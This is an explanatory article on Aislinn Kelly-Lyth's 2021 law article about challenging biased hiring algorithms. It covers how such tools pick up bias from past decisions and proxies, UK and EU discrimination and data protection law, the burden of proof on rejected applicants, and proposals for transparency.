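# Aislinn Kelly-Lyth's "Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms" (2021)

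## What is the article, and what problem does it address?

*Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* (2021) is a law article by Aislinn Kelly-Lyth about how UK law can address hiring algorithms that disadvantage women, ethnic minorities, disabled people or other groups that equality law protects. A hiring algorithm is any program that employers use to score, rank or filter job applicants, even if a person makes the final decision.

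Kelly-Lyth's argument has three steps. First, Kelly-Lyth finds that UK equality law and data protection law already apply to hiring algorithms, and that both balance the harms of these tools against their benefits, so some biased tools may be lawful. McCormack-George (2021), in the June 2021 conference report *Automation at Work and Automating Work*, summed up this part of the article as saying that much algorithmic discrimination is indirect, meaning that it comes from applying a neutral-looking practice to everyone, and that employers can sometimes justify it. Second, automated hiring is opaque, which makes the law hard to enforce. Third, to address this, Kelly-Lyth proposes a "transparent recruitment scheme" that would give employers an incentive to publish equality metrics, which are figures, such as the pass rates of men and women, that compare how an algorithm treats different groups.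 The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which regulates equality, would run the scheme together.

If existing law already covers biased algorithms, Parliament does not need to create a new prohibition, and what is missing is information. In a later paper, *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth recounts that the Government resisted a 2018 proposal on discriminatory automated decisions at work on the ground that the Equality Act already protected workers against them. In the 2021 article, she agrees with ministers about what the law covers on paper but disagrees about whether anyone can use it.

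"Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms" appeared in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, volume 41, issue 4, pages 899 to 928. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, had earlier listed a free preprint. Kelly-Lyth was then a researcher at the University of Oxford on algorithmic management, the use of software to do work that managers used to do. She became a barrister in 2022. According to Blackstone Chambers, where she practises, she later spent three months on secondment to the ICO, where her work included minimum standards for the documents her scheme relies on.

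### What hiring algorithms do

Employers usually hire through a series of small decisions, as the American research group Upturn (2018) pointed out, and software can play a part in each. Before anyone applies, automated predictions can steer a job advert towards some demographic groups, so that other people never learn of the vacancy. Once applications arrive, algorithms help recruiters quickly disqualify some candidates and prioritise others. Chatbots, video interviews and game-based tests may follow.

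For a more recent picture of British practice, the ICO talked to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). According to its *Key findings*, these employers mostly used automation early, before applicants had dealt with a person. Some tools scored and ranked CVs and written applications. Others scored applicants' performance in behavioural games or psychometric tests, or marked written answers and interview transcripts. Some assessed the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality type. The ICO did not come across any employers using AI on biometric data, for instance to read emotions from faces. But the employers had volunteered to talk, so they may well be more careful than average.

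They used the tools mainly for posts that attract very many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where CVs contain little to compare. One company in the ICO's account receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment.

That is also where the software has the most power over an individual. The ICO explains in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer may set a threshold score and reject anyone below it before a recruiter has looked at the application. Simple yes-or-no filters, such as a question about the right to work in the UK, do something similar, but anyone can see the rule they enforce. Scoring systems are harder cases because applicants see neither the criteria nor their score.

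Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. In April 2026 The Independent, in *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026), reported a survey by the job site CV-Library in which 83% of 500 recruiters were using AI in some capacity to speed up hiring. In the same research, 53% of jobseekers believed that AI had rejected an application of theirs without a human reading it, though most had no way to check. A month later, Workplace Journal's *UK lagging behind in AI recruitment, YouGov finds* (2026) described a poll for the screening company HireRight in which 42% of HR leaders in the UK reported making no use of AI for HR, a larger share than anywhere else in the survey. Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers* reports that 31% of organisations use AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022, but other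 numbers from the same survey concern vacancies in 2023, so the 31% is probably a couple of years old. None of these figures isolates the employers who let software score or reject people; a recruiter who asks a chatbot to draft a job advert would presumably count as a user. Fabris et al. (2023), in a survey of research on algorithmic hiring, cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for HR.

### How bias gets in

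Many scoring systems rely on machine learning. The developer gives the program past cases, such as old applications with a record of who got the job or who later did well, rather than specifying what makes a good candidate. The program finds the features that tend to go with success in those cases and uses them to score new applicants, and the employer may never learn what those features are.

Past decisions are the first source of trouble, because people decided what the record counts as "success". Suppose that managers at a firm have long preferred men, without meaning to. Men will then be over-represented among those whom the firm hired, praised and promoted, and a program that learns from this record will give higher marks to whatever those men had in common. Kelly-Lyth explains in her 2023 paper that the problem is hard to notice because such a program can look very accurate. It correctly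 predicts who will get good reviews and quick promotion, but the same managers make those decisions, so the outcome it predicts is itself unequal.

Deleting the column that records each applicant's sex or race does not solve this, because other facts, called proxies, can stand in for it. Atkinson (2020), in *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010*, gives the example of a postcode, which can indicate race where people of different ethnic backgrounds live in different districts. Proxies can be much less obvious, and several harmless-looking facts may together act as one. Kelly-Lyth imagines a firm whose model rewards slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. If women at that firm tend to talk faster, phrase things more tentatively and play other sports, the model sorts applicants partly by sex, even though it was never told their sex. Atkinson also points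 to a more ordinary cause of bias, the assumptions that developers build into the model.

A program also makes more mistakes about members of a group when its training data includes few examples of them, even if nobody treated the group unfairly in the past. Kelly-Lyth's example is a facial recognition system that is worse at recognising black women because its training photographs show mostly white men. The usual remedy is to collect more examples, but this helps only partly with disability, because disabilities vary so much between people. An applicant may do badly on a test because of her disability while other disabled applicants do fine, and an average for all disabled applicants would hide this.

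The best-known case of a biased hiring algorithm is an experimental tool for rating CVs that Amazon built and then scrapped, as Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018. Its developers trained it on about ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club, and to favour verbs more common on the CVs of male engineers. Amazon's engineers could neutralise the words they had found, but they could not be sure that the model would not use others in the same way. The case shows that such bias can arise in a well-resourced company that was not looking for it, but we can infer little from it about how common the bias is in the products that employers buy today.

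None of this settles whether employers do better with human recruiters, who have biases of their own. The law therefore has to weigh the benefits of hiring algorithms against the harms. Kelly-Lyth accepts in 2023 that an algorithm may be less biased than the people it replaces, and that employers may adopt one to make their workforce more diverse, citing page 908 of the 2021 article for the second point. She also cites the article's closing page for the view that automation could help to tackle long-standing inequalities in the labour market, since discriminatory criteria are easier to trace in software than in a manager's thinking. People whom the ICO surveyed for *Recruitment rewired* accepted that automated decisions could make hiring more consistent and less biased, but worried that they could also introduce new biases.

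### Two bodies of law and two regulators

The Equality Act 2010 is the main discrimination statute in Great Britain (Northern Ireland has its own legislation). The law firm Walker Morris notes in *AI and recruitment* that the Act protects job applicants as well as employees. It covers nine protected characteristics: sex, race, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. An applicant who thinks an employer rejected her unlawfully can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate an organisation or support a case.

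The Act brought together older British statutes on sex, race and disability, but much of its employment law also implements EU directives: two from 2000, one on race and the other on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and one from 2006 on sex equality. This is why British and EU lawyers borrow from each other on the subject. IFOW described the 2021 article as a study of hiring algorithms in the context of both EU and UK law, and Kelly-Lyth's 2023 paper on EU law relies on several British judgments.

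Data protection law came from the EU more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, since 2018, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. A CV is personal data, and so is the score an algorithm gives it. Employers must handle both lawfully, fairly and transparently, and the fairness requirement covers discrimination. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Algorithms and employment law*, points to ICO guidance that gives unbalanced training data and past discrimination as examples of what can go wrong. Parliament has since departed from the EU version by relaxing the restrictions on decisions made by software alone, so the law Kelly-Lyth assessed in 2021 was stricter on that point than today's.

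The ICO enforced these rules when Kelly-Lyth wrote. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions and existing powers, as the Government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The division of labour with the EHRC remains. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, a UK government guide, refers employers to both regulators for help with legal compliance, since a single biased algorithm can break both sets of rules.

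The article's proposal depends on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which an organisation must carry out before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures the organisation will take against those risks. Discrimination is one such risk, so an employer that properly assesses a hiring algorithm has good reason to compare how the tool treats different groups and record the result. Article 35 does not require the employer to publish that result. Kelly-Lyth's proposal would address this gap by making figures that employers already hold available to the public.

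In the ICO's recent review, not all employers had completed a full DPIA before they began, and many of the DPIAs that the regulator read fell short of the legal minimum. A few employers regularly checked their results for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair or considered whether its outcomes were discriminatory.

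## When does equality law forbid a biased hiring algorithm?

The Equality Act forbids two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination (section 13) means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and employers can hardly ever justify it. Indirect discrimination (section 19) means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a defence lawyers call objective justification. Most legal writing on hiring algorithms, including the 2021 article, concentrates on indirect discrimination, since few employers would tell a program to mark women down.

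### Proving indirect discrimination

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a graduate scheme, and a scoring tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interview. One of the rejected women brings a claim.

A claimant must first point to a "provision, criterion or practice" that the employer applied to everyone. This should be easy, since Atkinson has no doubt that using an algorithm is a practice, and Kelly-Lyth likens it to a written test on which one group does worse. Tribunals already hear challenges to such tests. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome successfully challenged an online multiple-choice test for trainee solicitors.

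She must then show that the practice puts women at a particular disadvantage. Of the 1,000 men, 200 passed (20%), compared with 12% of the women, so women passed 60% as often as men. At the men's rate, another 80 women would have reached interview.

UK law sets no fixed numerical threshold for how large the gap must be. American federal guidelines from 1978 use a ratio of four fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb. The ratio depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. The tool in the example passes 12% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 0.6, but it rejects 88% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of only 1.1. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a two-year qualifying period for unfair dismissal claims, 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice doubted that this gap was enough, but in 2000 a majority of the House of Lords decided that it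 was, because it had lasted for years. Sample size also matters. With 2,000 applicants, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the example about once in a million times. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, and ten men and six women had passed, the ratio would be the same but the gap could easily be due to luck.

The claimant does not have to explain why women do worse. The Supreme Court settled this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where older and ethnic minority candidates failed a promotion test more often and nobody knew the reason. This greatly helps a claimant challenging a program whose workings even its developers may not understand. But she must have suffered the disadvantage herself, and under *Essop* the employer can still show that she failed for some unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test.

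Once a claimant has shown both her group's disadvantage and her own, she has what Kelly-Lyth (2023) calls a prima facie case, and the employer must justify the tool. The applicants' qualifications would normally become relevant at this stage, since a gap in pass rates does not show whether the men and women were equally suitable. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of "unjustified" disparities, meaning those between similarly qualified people. They start from American law, but a British employer might well want to run the same comparison.

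### What the employer must show

The employer needs a legitimate aim. Saving money is unlikely to be enough by itself, but finding capable staff plainly is, and Atkinson expects employers to meet this requirement every time. The tool must also be suitable and reasonably necessary for achieving the aim. A tribunal will ask whether something less discriminatory would have achieved it. It will also weigh the employer's need against the harm, which counts for more the worse it is and the more people it affects.

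Kelly-Lyth concludes that an employer should switch to a less biased tool if one is equally accurate and reasonably available. She adds that employers arguably have to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from the tool they use (2021, p. 907).

If the employer in the graduate scheme example had used a rival tool that passed 170 men and 150 women, the pass rates would have been 17% and 15%, a ratio of about 0.88. Each tool sends 320 people to interview, and in trials 75% of each tool's picks were good at the job. Either tool would therefore give the employer 240 good candidates, but the rival would send 30 more women to interview, so the employer would struggle to argue that it needs the first tool.

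If only 70% of the rival's picks turned out well, the employer would get 224 good candidates instead of 240. A tribunal would then have to decide, without a legal formula, whether losing 16 good candidates outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap between men and women.

### Does accuracy justify a biased tool?

Some lawyers think employers will nearly always win this argument. Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the statistical basis of machine learning generally gives companies a "fast-track to justification" under EU law, from which much of the British test derives. If the tool is meant to predict who will do well, that is a legitimate aim. If it predicts well, it will probably beat human recruiters, so no equally effective alternative exists. In Hacker's view, the employer does not have to explain why the factors behind a score are relevant. Pablo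 Martínez-Ramil came to a similar conclusion in 2022.

In a shorter piece on the same research, Hacker says that the applicant can still try to "prove the model wrong" by showing that its apparent accuracy comes from biased training data, though she would need access to the data and the program. He distinguishes this from cases where a factor really does predict performance but also correlates with a protected characteristic. For example, people who live far from the workplace might do worse in the job and also mostly belong to an ethnic minority. Correcting biased data generally makes a tool more accurate, whereas removing a factor like distance makes it less accurate, which disadvantages the employer.

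Kelly-Lyth replied in 2023 that accuracy at predicting unequal outcomes, such as reviews by biased managers, need not count as accuracy in law. She suggests that a court could hold that some aims, such as hiring for "culture fit", are not legitimate because they merely preserve an unequal status quo. Or it could make the employer explain why the features that the tool rewards are appropriate for the job, instead of accepting a high accuracy score as enough.

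This reply also affects the arithmetic above, because the figures of 75% and 70% depend on somebody's judgement of who was good at the job. If managers underrate women, a tool that selects more women will look less accurate than it is, and the employer's apparent loss of 16 good candidates may not be real.

Kelly-Lyth seems right about the law's purpose, but she accepts that existing case law may support Hacker and argues only that the legislation does not require that approach. Her reply also does little to answer Hacker's commuting example, where the prediction is sound. A claimant in that case would have to argue that a less discriminatory alternative was available or that the harm outweighs the employer's need.

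### Less biased than people

An employer may also argue that the tool, though flawed, is fairer than the managers it replaced. Kelly-Lyth accepts that this can be true, and in 2023 tested the argument on two imaginary employers, A and B, whose managers give women lower ratings when choosing people for promotion. A adopts a tool that also scores women lower, but by less. B keeps its managers because it worries about biased algorithms.

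A probably wins. Hacker would accept its tool as proportionate if no less biased algorithm was available and the tool "significantly and verifiably" reduced bias. Kelly-Lyth thinks this outcome is likely, provided that the court accepts the tool as a suitable measure. Even if the tool is justified at first, it may later stop being so. B could lose if it knew about its managers' bias, turned down a workable alternative and did nothing else. Kelly-Lyth thinks a court is unlikely to turn this into a duty to buy a particular biased algorithm, because B has other options, such as training its managers or giving their ratings less weight.

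"Verifiably" is a demanding standard, and a general belief that software is fairer than people would not meet it. Much depends on the kind of tool. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, systems trained on video produced the largest disadvantages for protected groups across several studies.

### When removing bias is itself discrimination

An employer that tries to remove bias against one group can end up discriminating against another. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, objects to methods that force groups to have similar results regardless of any difference in how many of their members are qualified. Suppose the employer in the example sets a lower pass mark for women, so that 160 men and 160 women get through. Forty men who would otherwise have reached interview are then rejected because they are men.

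Poe relies on three European Court of Justice judgments about preferring women for public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a similar tie-break because the employer had to assess each candidate individually and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled that a university could not appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Poe argues that a tool with a built-in adjustment seems harder to justify than the *Marschall* rule, because it undervalues some people and overvalues others before anyone compares two candidates. Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act similarly lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if she is as qualified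 as her rival and the employer has no policy of preferring that group.

The objection is a good one against separate pass marks, but it does not apply to everything that people call debiasing. Poe accepts that employers may voluntarily drop neutral criteria that disadvantage one group, so an employer could stop the tool from rewarding a particular sport, or buy the rival tool, without favouring anyone because of sex. The objection also assumes that the tool's target is an accurate measure of merit. If the target is biased managers' ratings, correcting them is hard to describe as preferential treatment. The objection therefore does not defeat the duty that Kelly-Lyth proposed at page 907, but employers have to be careful how they carry it out.

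### Direct discrimination, and a change of emphasis

The balancing of harms and benefits that Kelly-Lyth described in 2021 applies to indirect discrimination. Employers cannot justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age or under a few narrow exceptions such as a genuine occupational requirement. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. Hacker's argument from accuracy therefore fails in such cases.

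Kelly-Lyth had changed her emphasis by 2023, when she listed page 906 of her own article among the works that had treated direct discrimination as comparatively less important. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) call a narrow focus on indirect discrimination "legally flawed" and argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. Direct discrimination requires neither intention nor malice, and in Kelly-Lyth's view a claimant does not have to identify a prejudiced individual. If an employer's scoring sheet took five points off anyone from a girls' school, the employer would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. She sees no reason to treat software differently, whether the employer built it or bought it.

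A tool can discriminate directly if it uses a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. British judges apply this idea strictly. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man, so this was direct sex discrimination. Everyone who loses out because of the criterion has to be a man, though some men can be unaffected. EU law is less strict. In a 2021 case, the European Court of Justice said that a ban on large religious or political signs at work could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though it would also apply to people wearing political signs. British courts do not have to follow EU judgments from after 2020.

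The difference could decide real cases. Auditors of one CV-screening tool found that it favoured applicants who were named Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, argues that favouring the name could be direct sex discrimination in EU law because it shuts out nearly all women, while lacrosse is probably too loosely connected with sex to count. Under the British test, even favouring the name would probably not be direct discrimination, because it shuts out most men too.

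A combination of facts can also be inseparable from a protected characteristic. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Its former pupils include both sexes, but those over a certain age are all male. They ask separately whether a criterion could stand in for the characteristic and whether the tool actually used it to someone's disadvantage. Ordinary statistics can fail to reveal that a criterion could stand in for a characteristic. In American census data on 48,842 people, the link between sex and a person's relationship to the householder is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet virtually everyone recorded as a husband is male.

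The other kind of direct discrimination concerns how someone reached a decision. A manager who marks women down because of their sex discriminates directly, even without realising it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that the same must hold for a program that learned to prefer men's traits from biased managers' past choices. This could cover many more tools, because the traits would not have to match sex exactly. It would also mean that an employer could not defend the tool that rewards slow speech and certain sports by trying to justify its use.

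Whether courts will accept this is uncertain. Kelly-Lyth herself asks how to tell a learned prejudice from a real sign of merit. Slow speech may correlate with high sales only because the firm's clients prefer dealing with men, and an employer may not discriminate to please its clients. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, deal only with inseparable criteria, because judges have decided unconscious bias cases by intuition and left no clear test for machines. A rejected applicant would therefore be wise to claim direct discrimination and keep indirect discrimination as a fallback.

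## What can a rejected applicant find out and prove?

When a hiring algorithm screens out an applicant, she usually gets a short email saying she was unsuccessful. The email probably won't mention a score or how other applicants did. If she suspects discrimination, she still has to produce the first evidence.

Under section 136 of the Equality Act, a rejected applicant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude, if it heard no other explanation, that the employer discriminated. If she does, the employer must prove that it did not. For indirect discrimination, she must show that her group was disadvantaged and that she was too. For direct discrimination, she needs facts suggesting that a protected characteristic, or something inseparable from it, lowered her score. Showing that she is a well-qualified woman and that a man was chosen instead is not enough. The Court of Appeal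 said in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible.

British judges have made little allowance for claimants who lack evidence. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs with his employer, which did not call the people who had turned him down as witnesses. The Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts from which the tribunal could infer discrimination, and that the tribunal was free not to hold the missing witnesses against Royal Mail. Until 2014 a claimant could send the employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw conclusions from evasive answers, but Parliament repealed that procedure. A tribunal can order the employer to disclose documents once a claimant sues, but she has to decide whether to sue before she sees them.

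### When the employer holds the evidence

The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem before employers used hiring algorithms, in the pay case *Danfoss* (1989). According to ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a law report of the case, the employer paid supplements based on criteria that only it knew, and women earned less on average than men. The court ruled that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

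In her 2023 paper, Kelly-Lyth cites *Danfoss* to show that courts have long dealt with opaque decisions. An unexplained score is much like the unexplained pay supplements in that case. But the Danish union already had pay figures for 157 workers, while a job applicant has no colleagues whose results she can compare with her own.

Patrick Kelly tried to get such a comparison. He applied for a master's degree in social science at University College Dublin in 2002 and believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman offered a place. He asked for details of the other applicants. In 2011, according to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not entitle him to them. It added that a refusal to disclose might sometimes make the rules on proof ineffective, and left the Irish court to decide whether that was so in his case. In May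 2012, the High Court in Dublin found that the European ruling did not favour him, as The Irish Times reported in *ECJ ruled against applicant in 10-year-old case*.

Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, got slightly further. She twice applied for a post as an experienced software developer at Speech Design, a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She alleged discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job. In *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union again found no right to the information, but said that a refusal to grant any access could be one of the facts that point to discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design did not interview her even though it accepted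 that her expertise matched the advertisement.

This is of limited help, because a refusal is only one factor, and an employer that sends a bland paragraph about its recruitment process has not refused all access. Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis, whose proposal Kelly-Lyth discussed in 2023, go further. They suggest that national courts could treat a refusal to disclose how an algorithm performs as helping to establish a prima facie case, because EU law requires that people can enforce their rights effectively. That argument is harder to make in Britain, where Parliament removed the general principles of EU law from domestic law at the end of 2023.

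### Unexplainable programs and undisclosed results

In the 2021 article, Kelly-Lyth blames weak enforcement on opacity, which can mean that nobody understands the program or that the employer does not share what it knows. In 2023, Kelly-Lyth separates these two meanings and thinks the second is the real problem.

It is unclear how many employers use models that even the developers cannot explain. Kelly-Lyth cites the American law professor Michael Selmi, who in 2021 thought such models made up a fairly small share of the algorithms in use. That estimate is probably out of date, since developers can now build CV-screening tools on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

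Even so, a claimant does not need to understand the program. For indirect discrimination, *Essop* lets her rely on its results. For direct discrimination, someone could run her application again with only the protected characteristic changed and see whether the score improves. If the employer cannot explain the outcome, a court could find that it has failed to justify the tool, and in a direct discrimination case the claimant should win. An unexplainable program may be a bigger legal risk for the employer than for the claimant, provided that her case gets far enough that the employer has to answer it.

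The usual obstacle for a rejected applicant is that she cannot see the results or run the test. Kelly-Lyth calls this "man-made opacity". She points out that automation makes discrimination easier to detect for anyone who has the data, but makes victims less likely to notice it.

### What data protection law lets her ask for

Data protection law gives an applicant some rights to information that discrimination law does not. When an employer collects her data, it must tell her how it will use that data. She can also make a subject access request, which obliges the employer to give her a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including any score.

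If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects her, the GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Parviainen reads this as covering the criteria that the tool considers, why they are relevant and what kinds of personal data it uses. If the tool only assists a recruiter, the employer only has to give her basic information about how it uses her data. So how much she can learn may depend on whether somebody looked at the ranking before the rejections went out.

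Lawyers long disagreed about whether the "logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. The European Court of Justice settled this for the EU in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court ruled that the customer could demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the program had actually applied to their data. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

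Such an explanation could help a job applicant. Suppose she learns that she would have been interviewed if she had not had an 18-month career gap. Women take more career breaks than men to look after children, so she now has a specific criterion to challenge, but she would still need figures on its effect. Like other EU judgments from after 2020, the ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

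### The rules on decisions by software alone

When Kelly-Lyth wrote the 2021 article, Article 22 of the GDPR also let employers leave such decisions entirely to software only if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorised it, or if the person explicitly consented. In December 2020 the ICO advised that solely automated hiring in the private sector was probably illegal, in a piece WiredGov carried as *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions*. That view makes sense because an employer can seldom show that it needs to keep people out of the decision, and an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse consent.

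The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule in the UK. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*, organisations may now make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they process special category data. That category includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore let a program reject people on its own if it provides safeguards, including ways for candidates to contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* adds that the ICO expects employers to tell candidates about automated decisions when collecting their data, answering a subject access request and using the tool. The Act is in force, though Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* describes the ICO as still consulting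 on new guidance.

Employers can avoid these duties if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. Keystone Law says this person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, so clicking "approve" on a list of rejections would not count. EU law may be stricter, since the European Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

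The British reform mostly removes a rejected applicant's argument that the employer should never have let software reject her. But it also gives employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision, and an employer that admits to automation owes the applicant information and a review. However, the ICO warns in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that candidates may have limited access to these safeguards.

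### Why one person's data is not enough

Even a complete answer to a subject access request describes only one person. The applicant may learn that she scored 54 and needed 60, but not that the tool passed men more often than women. Kelly-Lyth made this objection in the 2021 article, and her 2023 paper cites pages 914 and 921 of that article for the point that data protection rights are highly individual and do not give claimants the comparative information they need.

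Rejected applicants could in principle all request their data and pool the answers. Kelly-Lyth says group lawsuits based on mass access requests face various barriers in practice, again citing page 921. One obvious barrier is that the applicants do not know each other. Another is that, with pass rates like those in the graduate scheme example, about 160 men and 160 women would have to take part to distinguish the gap from chance at the usual 5% level. Applicants who reached interview also have little reason to join, and nobody can calculate a pass rate without them.

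People who already work for a company are better placed than rejected applicants to find out about automated decisions. Kelly-Lyth's *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* (2021) notes that Uber and Ola drivers used the GDPR in a Dutch court in 2021 to obtain some information about automated decisions affecting them. Drivers can find one another and organise, which is harder for applicants because they don't know one another and are competing for the same job.

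### The EU's AI Act

In the same piece, Kelly-Lyth examined the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which classed recruitment tools as "high-risk". The draft put most duties on the companies that sell the tools. These companies had to tell employers how to interpret and use the output, but the people assessed got almost no information. Kelly-Lyth complained that the draft, unlike the GDPR, did not mention these people or their representatives. She suggested giving workers access to the technical documentation, which would include the system's accuracy for particular groups. Those accuracy figures would be close to the comparative evidence that access requests fail to provide.

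The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives rejected applicants some help. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system. Article 86 lets a person who is seriously affected by a resulting decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human recruiter made the final choice, so it covers more decisions than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Parviainen thinks the explanation could help applicants identify proxies, though it is uncertain how much detail employers will have to give. But the explanation covers only the decision about that applicant, and Article 86 does not give her access to the technical documentation.

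Under the Act, this right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Those for recruitment tools would then apply from December 2027 at the latest. The Act is not part of UK law, so someone applying to a British employer for a job in Britain cannot normally rely on it.

### Testing the tool from outside

Parviainen argues that EU law already allows applicants to meet the burden of proof, even in direct discrimination cases. Applicants only have to show that discrimination is probable, and judges could infer it from a hiring tool's results without examining how the tool works. If the tool ranks women's CVs below comparable CVs from men, the employer should have to explain why.

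Applicants could obtain such results by submitting hundreds of pairs of applications, written with generative AI, that differ only in a protected characteristic. Researchers and campaigners have long used this method, called situation testing, on human recruiters. Parviainen expects it to work on tools with fixed rules but doubts its value for tools built on large language models, which can score the same CV differently each time.

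That doubt seems overstated. Random variation makes any single pair uninformative, but it would largely cancel out over several hundred pairs, and a consistent gap would still show. The variation is a bigger problem for the lighter test that Parviainen proposes for very opaque tools. Under that test, an applicant would show that she met the advertised requirements, belonged to a protected group and was not chosen, and that a similar test application without signs of her group did better. If the tool's results vary at random, one chance difference could shift the burden of proof to an employer that did nothing wrong.

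Parviainen accepts that an employer that does not understand its own tool might be unable to rebut the claim, so in practice employers could use only tools they can explain. She considers this fair because the employer chooses the tool and can demand information from the seller. She also argues that applicants should face a lower threshold of proof when an employer breaches its duties to inform them. She cites a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume fault when a company ignored an order to disclose evidence. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

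Situation testing works only while the vacancy is open, and the employer may notice hundreds of similar applications. Parviainen concedes that applicants might need to hire experts. Made-up CVs cannot test a behavioural game or a video interview. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Kratzer* (2016) that somebody who applies only to claim compensation has no claim under EU law, so the tests would have to support a genuine applicant's case. Parviainen shows that judges could make the first step much easier without new legislation, but an ordinary applicant would still need a union, a campaign group or a regulator to gather the evidence.

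### Manjang v Uber Eats

The best-known British claim about a biased algorithm at work came from a courier, not a job applicant. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, had to photograph himself so that facial recognition software could confirm his identity. Uber Eats removed him from its platform in 2021 after repeated mismatches. He claimed race discrimination, and the tribunal refused to strike out his case. In 2023, Kelly-Lyth cited it as a pending example of litigation that was still rare.

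Manjang's case never reached a full hearing. In March 2024 the EHRC announced that Uber Eats had paid him a settlement. No tribunal decided whether the software was discriminatory or who had to prove what, so the case set no precedent. It shows that an individual can get a large company to pay, but the EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped fund his case.

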